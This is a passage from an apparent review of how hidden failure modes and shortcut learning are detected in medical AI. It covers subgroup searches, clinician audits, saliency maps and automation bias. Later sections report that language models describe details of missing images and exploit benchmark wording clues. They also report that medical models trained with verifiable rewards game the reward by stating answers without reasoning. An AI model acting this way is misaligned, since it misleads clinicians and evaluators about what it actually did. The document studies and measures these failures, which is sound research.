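In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), of the medical imaging company AZmed, grouped X-rays by how much of each image consists of fine detail and how much of broad areas of light and dark, without using a network's representation. They compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes and with the same share of diseased patients. The AUC varied consistently more between their groups than between the random ones, in some cases almost twice as much.

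Halimi and colleagues' most striking result is harder to interpret. For fluid around the lung in the NIH collection, groups based on age, sex or the direction of the X-ray had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.86, while the worst group found by their method had an AUC of 0.645. That group appears to be the one they made by merging every cluster of fewer than ten images, since the drop they report for the merged group gives exactly 0.645. Its members may have nothing in common except being unusual. In a Spanish collection, the equivalent group scored above average for two of the three findings. The researchers found no visible or demographic difference that readily explained the results, so a hospital could at most send unusual images to a human reader first.

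They avoided network representations because networks learn to discard differences that don't help with their task. If blur or noise makes a classifier fail, its representation may contain no trace of the blur or noise, and clustering then won't group the affected images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this limit in 2020, writing that clustering works only if the important subgroups are separable in the representation. The limit matters less for shortcuts, because a model can't rely on a cue that its representation has lost.

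A representation from another network may preserve information that the classifier discards, but it also leaves some out. On chest X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues found similar performance gaps whether they used a network trained on everyday photographs and captions or one trained on biomedical images. These results don't guarantee that either network's representation contains a signal as faint as one scanner's noise.

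Even if a search groups the right images together, someone still has to recognise what they share. That may be impossible when it is something people can't see, such as a scanner's field strength.

### Letting a language model pick out the cues

All of these searches except the clustering itself depend on the model making errors, so they fail when the cue matches the diagnosis in every test case. If every pneumothorax patient has a drain and nobody else does, a drain detector makes no mistakes and there is no high-error group to find. In a November 2026 experiment, Fel and colleagues at the company Goodfire set up this situation and asked a language model which features of the images looked spurious.

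Their training set contained 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, one per patient. Half the patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half had neither. A fixed network turned each X-ray into 768 numbers, and the researchers trained only a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. After ordinary training, the classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 33.3%. The same classifier reached 56.0% when trained on data in which drains did not predict the disease.

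The search for cues had five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the image network's numbers as a combination of a few features from a stock of 12,288. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a tube.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate training images with a pneumothorax from those without.
3. For each feature, show Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays on which the feature is most active, with the active area highlighted, and ask it to rate from 0 to 10 how spurious the feature is.
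4. Use the features rated 8 or higher to score a pool of 600 X-rays. Within each diagnosis, subtract the average representation of the lowest-scoring images from that of the highest-scoring ones. The difference is a direction v that stands for the cue.
5. Retrain the classifier with a penalty for relying on v.

In its simplest form, the penalty changes the quantity that training minimises to

loss + λ(w · v)²

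where w is the classifier's list of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If w · v is zero, moving an image's representation along v, from "no drain" towards "drain", leaves the output unchanged. The representation can still contain the drain, but the classifier no longer uses that direction.

The researchers told Claude in one set of instructions that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and in another they described spurious cues in general terms, without mentioning drains. With the general instructions, Claude selected 38 features, including drains, monitor leads, lettering and image borders. The researchers extended v to several directions because drains differ in position and angle. With either set of instructions, some versions of the penalty matched or beat training on balanced data.

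There is good evidence that Claude found the drains. The researchers also computed a drain direction from existing labels, and the eight directions derived from Claude's choices captured 98% of its length. Eight random directions in the same 768-dimensional space would capture about 10%.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. With 25 patients in each group, the difference between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients, and a method could beat balanced training by classifying one or two more patients correctly. The lowest accuracy among four small groups also tends to understate that group's true accuracy. A classifier that was right 70% of the time in every group would have a worst-group accuracy of about 60% on a test set this small. And 56.0% is hardly better than tossing a coin, so a detector that only matched it would not be useful.

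The procedure still used drain labels. Claude never saw them, but the researchers used them to fill the pool of 600 X-rays with 150 of each combination of drain and pneumothorax status. Without that balance, the pool might have contained too few drained patients without a pneumothorax, or undrained patients with one, to separate the drain from the disease. The researchers also used drain labels to choose the penalty strength and the number of directions, based on worst-group accuracy on another 100 patients.

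Claude also used its own medical knowledge, since it had to recognise a drain on an X-ray and know that a drain is a treatment. Even the general instructions helped by listing real signs of a pneumothorax, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, and typical spurious cues, such as medical devices and image borders. A language model can therefore do some of a radiologist's work on cues that medicine already understands. The experiment provides no evidence that it could identify a cue like MRI field strength, which might not be visible in five highlighted images.

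### Training on the groups that a search finds

Once a search has produced groups, developers can use them to train a better model. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, which *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* describes as using group labels to improve performance on the worst group. If θ stands for the model's weights and L_g(θ) for its average loss in group g, Group DRO looks for

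min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

Unlike ordinary training, Group DRO concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss, however small it is.

In the earlier example of models A and B, ordinary training favoured A. On untreated patients, the worse group for both models, the loss is 0.67 for A and 0.42 for B, so Group DRO favours B. The groups don't have to be perfect. If 17% of the patients in the supposedly untreated group have drains, as in the high-error cluster for CXR-14, the losses in that group become 0.57 for A and 0.41 for B, so Group DRO still favours B.

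Wrong diagnostic labels are a more serious problem. A group may have the highest loss because many of its labels are wrong, as with the degenerative joints in MURA. Group DRO would then train the model to reproduce those mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested whether the groups CAPRA infers improve five training methods on three kinds of image. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The table shows three of the five methods. DFR uses balanced data to retrain only a network's last layer, and DPE combines many varied classifiers.

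| Training method | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 51.5% → 69.9% | 20.5% → 33.2% | 48.1% → 61.4% |
| DFR | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |
| DPE | 66.9% → 79.0% | 39.1% → 49.4% | 69.6% → 71.5% |

Group DRO improved a lot partly because its initial performance was so low. Without CAPRA, it relied on groups found by another algorithm, and the researchers acknowledge that the method is not well suited to missing attributes. On skin lesions, even the best combination was right less than half the time in its worst group.

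The exception was DFR on chest X-rays. Adding CAPRA lowered worst-group accuracy by 3.2 points and reduced balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on patients with and without the disease, from 89.5% to 81.0%. DFR alone had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on chest X-rays, so a developer who already used it would have made the model worse by adding the inferred groups. Li and colleagues suggest that DFR had already captured most of the important differences between groups, but that would explain a small gain better than a loss.

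The worst group in these results is also only the worst of the recorded ones, such as age groups, sexes and X-ray views.

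## Review by clinicians

Most of those searches ended with a person trying to work out what a group of images had in common. Clinicians can also look for faults more directly, by reviewing a model's errors, judging explanations of its answers, or checking its answers while they treat patients. These tasks give them very different information. A clinician auditing errors already knows the right answers and sees many mistakes side by side, while a clinician on a ward sees one patient at a time and may not learn the right answer for weeks, if ever.

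### Reading the errors

In an error audit, an expert looks for what a model's mistakes have in common. The expert needs a test set whose correct answers don't depend on the model. The expert gathers the missed cases and false alarms, then looks for features that are more common among them than among the cases the model got right.

The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains was reading CheXNet's errors as a group. If 20% of all pneumothoraces had no drain, the published sensitivities imply that nearly four in five of the missed ones had none. Someone looking at a single missed case would have had little reason to notice that there was no drain.

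Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an error audit can find subgroups nobody listed in advance, and that it takes less work than labelling every subgroup. But the audit depends on what the auditor can recognise, and a rare, dangerous kind of failure may hardly appear among the errors.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) later reported a full audit of the Adelaide hip fracture network in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They tested it on 200 hips with a fracture and 200 without, and compared it with five radiologists. They used X-ray reports, surgical records, later scans and at least six months of follow-up to establish which hips were fractured. The network had a higher sensitivity (95.5%) and specificity (99.5%) than any of the radiologists.

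The comparison was somewhat unfair to the radiologists. They had no clinical information about the patients, and the researchers counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a "no". Counting it as a "yes" raised the radiologists' AUC from 0.969 to 0.985, close to the network's 0.994.

The audit began with subgroups chosen in advance, some of which appear here.

| Hips | Cases | Network's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
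|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| Patients over 80 | 225 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
| Cervical fractures | 23 | 0.984 | 0.982 |
| Subtle fractures | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Severely displaced fractures | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The researchers saw nothing obviously wrong in these results. A radiologist then reviewed the network's ten errors, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and thought abnormal bones came up too often. To check, the researchers relabelled the test set and found six hips with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disturbs the normal texture of bone. The network had got three of the six wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

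With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from 12% to 88%. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, three or more would have landed in a given group of six about once in 4,600 tries. The radiologist picked this group after seeing the errors, which weakens the evidence. But even with 100 such groups, the chance of finding at least one with three or more errors would be only about 2%. The researchers did no significance tests because they intended the audit to suggest possible problems, not prove them.

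The network also missed a fracture that a doctor would easily see, because its pieces had moved well apart. The network's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If this fracture belonged to one of those groups, the network must have given it a higher probability than nearly every healthy hip, but one still below the threshold.

Reading the Adelaide errors could not have revealed the most serious problem, which appeared when the network was tested on 81 hips from Stanford University's hospital. Its AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold chosen in Adelaide it missed ten of 40 fractures, and its sensitivity fell to 75%. The network still ranked most of the fractures above the healthy hips, but it gave many of them much lower probabilities. To find more than 95% of the Stanford fractures, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001. They wrote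 in an earlier version of the paper, included in Oakden-Rayner's thesis, that they had no reasonable explanation for the shift.

An auditor may also be unable to see the feature a network relies on. Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, blurred mammograms by varying amounts and showed 720 examinations to ten radiologists and five networks. For soft tissue lesions, blurring had no measurable effect on the radiologists, but it made the networks less confident and worse at separating cancers from other cases. Much of the fine detail the networks used lay outside the regions the radiologists had marked as most suspicious. A radiologist auditing these networks would therefore probably look in the wrong place, whether or not that detail is real evidence of cancer.

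### Reading the model itself

Some models are simple enough for doctors to read. Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built one to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The model adds up a separate contribution from each fact about the patient:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

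The model also includes terms for some pairs of facts. A doctor can inspect each f as a graph, and the graph for asthma showed that having asthma *lowered* the predicted risk of death.

Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they knew why it looked protective in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the prompt treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that made these patients' risk look low.

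An error audit would probably have missed this pattern. Asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care as those in the training set, so most of them survived, as the model predicted. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but using it to change their care would have been dangerous. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

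The doctors noticed the asthma graph because it contradicted something they knew. A graph that agrees with medical knowledge gets less scrutiny, even if it reflects a quirk of the records. For instance, risk could rise with age partly because older patients are frailer and partly because they are treated less aggressively, and the graph would look the same as if frailty were the only cause.

This approach also needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age and asthma. A single pixel of an X-ray has no such meaning, so researchers usually try to explain an image classifier's outputs after training it.

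### Explaining one answer at a time

"Saliency map" is another name for the kind of heat map that highlighted the metal token in the pneumonia study. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter:

importance of pixel i = |∂(output) / ∂(pixel i)|

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network detected there. Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam discussed a map for CheXNet in which even the brightest area contained both useful and useless information. The network might have responded to cloudy lung, the edge of the heart or some texture left by the X-ray machine, and people tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used. The three researchers also cited experiments in which untrained networks produced plausible-looking maps, and others in which maps barely changed after small edits to an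 image had made the network's answer wrong.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that nobody suspects. They deliberately trained faulty networks. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they added the tag to other X-rays and required the answer to switch to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

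When the tag was in the image, maps from the faulty network usually highlighted it. Their average similarity to a map that marked only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 is a perfect match. But maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it to some extent, and their similarities were 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. The maps were much worse at revealing a blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

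An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would give no warning in that case, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, maps from the faulty and sound networks did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own standard. However, an auditor rarely has a sound copy of the network to compare, and a difference between maps would not identify the tag.

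They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw scores for how much the answer depended on a named concept, and others saw the training images that most influenced the answer. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median rating, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

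| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who both saw concept scores and knew about possible cues clearly rejected the faulty model. Saliency maps and concept scores may have raised some doubt among the others, who rated the faulty model 3, one point lower than the sound one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop anyone from releasing a product. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanations and argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all.

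The participants judged dogs, so the result may not carry over to doctors judging patients. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease).

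The clinicians first diagnosed two patients without help. They then saw predictions for six more, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that diagnosed overweight patients with heart failure. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density or body fat.

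| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Ordinary model and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study doesn't rule out a useful benefit, but it does show that heat maps left most of the harm in place.

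The clinicians had a harder task than an error auditor would. To detect the age bias, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, connect thin bone with old age, and conclude that the model was using age. Three of the predictions they saw were biased, and they did not know which. An auditor who could sort a few hundred predictions by patient age might have seen the problem at once.

Later studies did not repeat this design exactly, and their results are mixed. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. Although 88% thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, half trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation tested. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy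 was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when a saliency map was added to the prediction. The last increase was not significant.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites work by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps with the model's answer than when they saw the answer alone. The article accepts that the maps may not reliably reveal spurious cues, but argues that they can still help doctors tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

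These findings are compatible if maps help radiologists catch some kinds of error more than others. When the model reports a lesion and the map highlights a rib, the radiologist knows where to look again and can tell from the image whether the model was wrong. But if the map highlights a patient's body fat, the radiologist has to guess how the model treats other patients.

### Checking answers in daily use

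Clinicians who check a model's answers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A model that misses a pneumothorax could cause an error of omission, because the radiologist may not open that X-ray urgently.

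*Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had made up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
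|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when a suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group usually followed it or made some other mistake. The size of the effect may not apply to real products, because readers could come to distrust a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, incorrect AI advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more to a system when its answer is harder to check. This is a problem for hidden subgroups with subtle features, where the doctor has the least independent evidence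 to check the answer against.

A trial can still show an overall benefit. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without a model's help. The displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 cases (2.3%), and the model's help improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

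But clinicians' average accuracy can hide a badly served subgroup of patients, just as a model's average accuracy can. Suppose a model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points for 95% of patients, as Jabbour and colleagues' ordinary model did, and lowered it by 11.3 points for the other 5%, as their biased model did. Average accuracy would rise by 0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3 = 2.2 points, which would count as a success in a trial. Even if the badly served group made up 20% of patients, average accuracy would be about the same as without the model.

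Language models can offer a diagnosis with fluent reasons for it, and trials with doctors show both gains and overreliance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of these trials. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone. They should have done so if the doctors had reliably kept the AI's right answers and corrected its wrong ones.

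The same paper cites research in which language models' explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, despite errors in the explanations. Models that read images can also describe findings that aren't there. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states both effects in its title. The review for psychologists describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias even when a language model was wrong.

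Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not, so the doctors apparently weren't copying the assessments. This doesn't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong, which is what matters for a hidden subgroup.

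### How much 500 reviews can establish

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

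Suppose that 1% of patients belong to a hidden subgroup, such as people with a rash that resembles acne, and that the system fails 20% of that subgroup. These rates are invented and are not estimates for the real system. The chance that a given patient is in the subgroup and the system fails them is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2%, and the chance of at least one such failure among n patients is 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

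| Patients reviewed | At least one failure | At least three failures | At least one failure recognised, if physicians recognise 45.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 500 | 63% | 8% | 37% |

The first column of probabilities assumes that physicians recognise every failure they see. The last column uses the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly after a wrong suggestion, and that share may not apply to acne. The middle column matters because a single bad prescription looks like an isolated mistake. The hip fracture auditor had three errors on abnormal bones to compare, and the Utah review would have only an 8% chance of including as many failures.

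Choosing patients from the affected subgroup would help far more than reviewing more patients. Ten patients from the subgroup would have an 89% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 63% for 500 patients chosen at random. But reviewers would first have to suspect that the model does worse on that subgroup.

They could learn more from the same 500 reviews by doing an error audit, in which they follow up the patients and compare the cases that went badly. Expert review is most likely to find a fault when the right answer comes from a source other than the model, the expert can compare many cases, and a person can recognise the feature those cases share. A physician who approves plausible prescriptions one at a time has little of this information, and each approval can make the system seem safer without testing its weak points.

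If physicians reviewed 500 patients' cases and correctly found no failures, the failure rate across all patients would be below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But only about five of those patients would have come from the hidden subgroup, so at the same confidence level, the system could still be failing up to 45% of patients in that subgroup.

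## Medical language models and explicit rewards

Most of the models discussed so far answer one fixed question about one kind of image. Large language models answer almost any medical question in words, and many can also read images. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They also train many of them by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward. Benchmark scores and training rewards are both proxies for good medical judgement, and both have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

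### Image questions without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models questions about images but left out the images. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the questions came from six benchmarks, three of them medical. The prompts did not indicate that an image was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

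On a separate set of 200 questions without images, the models tested described details of the nonexistent picture more than 60% of the time on average, rather than pointing out that it was missing. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing heart tracing, skin photograph, chest X-ray, brain scan or tissue slide, 200 times for each type of image. Its most common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could still report cancer.

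The share of accuracy a model keeps without images somewhat overstates the problem, because guessing also earns points. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model with 70% accuracy would keep 71% of that score by guessing at random. The paper also gives counts of correct answers without images for three of the benchmarks, and these imply lower shares for the strongest model. The table shows MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 expert-level questions with five options each.

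| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

All three scored much higher than the 20% expected from guessing. But Gemini 3 Pro gained slightly more from the images (39.9 points) than it scored without them, which contradicts the paper's statement that no model did so on any benchmark. The counts may come from a different run.

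Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it outperformed every leading model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The small model had been trained on the benchmark's own training questions, which the radiologists had not studied, so the result doesn't mean that it had learned more about X-rays than a radiologist. The result shows how much information the questions contain about the answers. In the pneumonia study, the program that was given only the hospital did well for the same reason.

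Benchmark designers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check misses some of them. When Asadi and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.1, the model scored lower than it had when nobody mentioned the missing image. They suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the questions only when it answers as though the image were there.

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, this removed 77% of the questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Lucky guesses could account for much of the deletion. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a benchmark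 even if every question required its image. The 15.4% is below chance, perhaps because the text of the remaining questions points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Changing one part of a question at a time

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Clinicians also picked out 175 NEJM questions that should be unanswerable without the image. The table shows results for two of the models.

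| Questions | GPT-5, with → without images | GPT-4o, with → without images |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* (1,141) | 86.6% → 82.9% | 69.9% → 68.9% |
| NEJM (743) | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.9% → 37.3% |
| NEJM, image required (175) | 66.3% → 37.7% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The *JAMA* questions include a patient's history, and a good doctor can often make a diagnosis from that alone, so the small drop in score is not necessarily a sign of cheating. The score is misleading only if someone reads it as a measure of how well a model interprets images.

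In the last row, GPT-5 scored almost twice the 20% expected from guessing, on questions whose text gave no clue to the answer. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is what a patient would want. A refusal scores zero and a blind guess scores one fifth of a point on average, so accuracy ranks guessing above refusing even though guessing is worse, as a hackable proxy can.

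Gu and colleagues then replaced all four incorrect options with options from unrelated questions. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the level expected from guessing. It had apparently used the original combination of options, which it may have seen before because many of these questions are online. With images, the same change raised its accuracy to 90.9%, because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. Shuffling the options lowered its accuracy without images by 5.7 points, but that is a difference of only ten questions, so chance could explain it.

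For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-5 relies on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored at most 17%, so the image did influence GPT-5. The new images may also have been harder to read.

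### Removing the clues from the wording

Exam writers have long known that the right option in a multiple-choice question is often the longest, because it needs the most qualification. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use such clues. They used GPT-5.4 to suggest small edits that removed a clue without changing the medical content or the right answer, and ran 17 model configurations 20 times on both versions of each question.

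Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on 306 questions in which the right answer had been noticeably longer or more specific than the others. It fell by 4.8 points when telltale phrases about location or direction were removed, and by 3.5 points when wrong options containing words such as "always" or "never" were toned down.

An edit can also make a question legitimately harder, for example by making a wrong answer more plausible. The researchers therefore tracked which answers the models switched to. After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. This rules out a general loss of accuracy, but the edited option may still have become more believable. Experts reviewed a sample of 150 edits to answer options and judged 142 medically valid.

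The researchers also built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions, by filtering and repairing questions from three existing benchmarks. The middle column below gives averages for 13 openly available model configurations on the six original datasets.

| What the model received | Original datasets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
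| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On MedQA-MM, models that saw only the text scored far below chance. As with B-Clean, selection explains at least part of this, since the researchers chose questions partly by how much they depended on the image. Scores with images are also low, both because reading images is hard and because some of the questions or data are faulty. In a separate sample of 70 errors, the researchers attributed 29 to such faults. A filter that keeps questions models get wrong will also keep faulty questions, just as training on the worst-scoring subgroup can concentrate on wrong labels.

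Newer models have superseded all the general-purpose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in these three studies, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the questions still have the same flaws, and a stronger model may be better at finding them.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model practises on questions whose answers a program can check. For a multiple-choice medical question, training works like this:

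1. The model writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by a final answer.
2. The program compares the final answer with the answer key and gives a reward R, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training procedure subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the reward the model would usually get.
4. It adjusts the model's weights in proportion to (R − b) × ∇ log π(response | question), where π is the probability the model gave to that response and ∇ is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest.

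Training therefore makes a response more likely if it earns more reward than expected, and less likely if it earns less. Suppose a model writes four responses to one question, two of them right, and the baseline is 0.5. Each right response scores 0.5 above the baseline, whether the model reasoned carefully or guessed, because the program checks only the answer. Wang and colleagues also note in their survey of reward hacking that an objective check of the answer can still leave a gap between the reward and sound reasoning.

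### Skipped reasoning

Developers often tell a model to put its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied two ways in which medical models broke this format. Some stated the answer in the reasoning section without giving reasons. Others wrote their reasoning outside the section meant for it. An earlier medical training project had reported both problems but offered no fix.

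Bin Tarek and Beheshti detected them with simple rules and subtracted a penalty for each:

reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer leak − 0.3 × wrong structure

The leak score measures how closely the reasoning section resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and counts only above a threshold. The structure penalty applies when a response has too many words before the reasoning section. Two 3-billion-parameter models were trained on 1,000 medical exam questions, then tested on 200 similar questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark.

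| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with penalties | Hacking rate, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, similar questions | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen, other benchmark | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama, similar questions | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
| Llama, other benchmark | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

The penalties clearly changed Qwen's behaviour. The differences for Llama are small enough to be chance, so the penalties may not have caused its five-point drop in accuracy on unfamiliar questions, but there is no sign that they helped on those questions either.

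"Hacking" may also be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Qwen broke the rules in 60% of its responses to the exam questions before any of this training, when it had no reward to exploit. The measurement is also weak because the same kind of rule determined both the penalty and the hacking rate. A model that learned to avoid the stock phrases but still gave no real reasons would be counted as no longer hacking. Ratings of reward hacking from two language models did not resolve this, since they were essentially uncorrelated.

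### Vague and padded diagnoses

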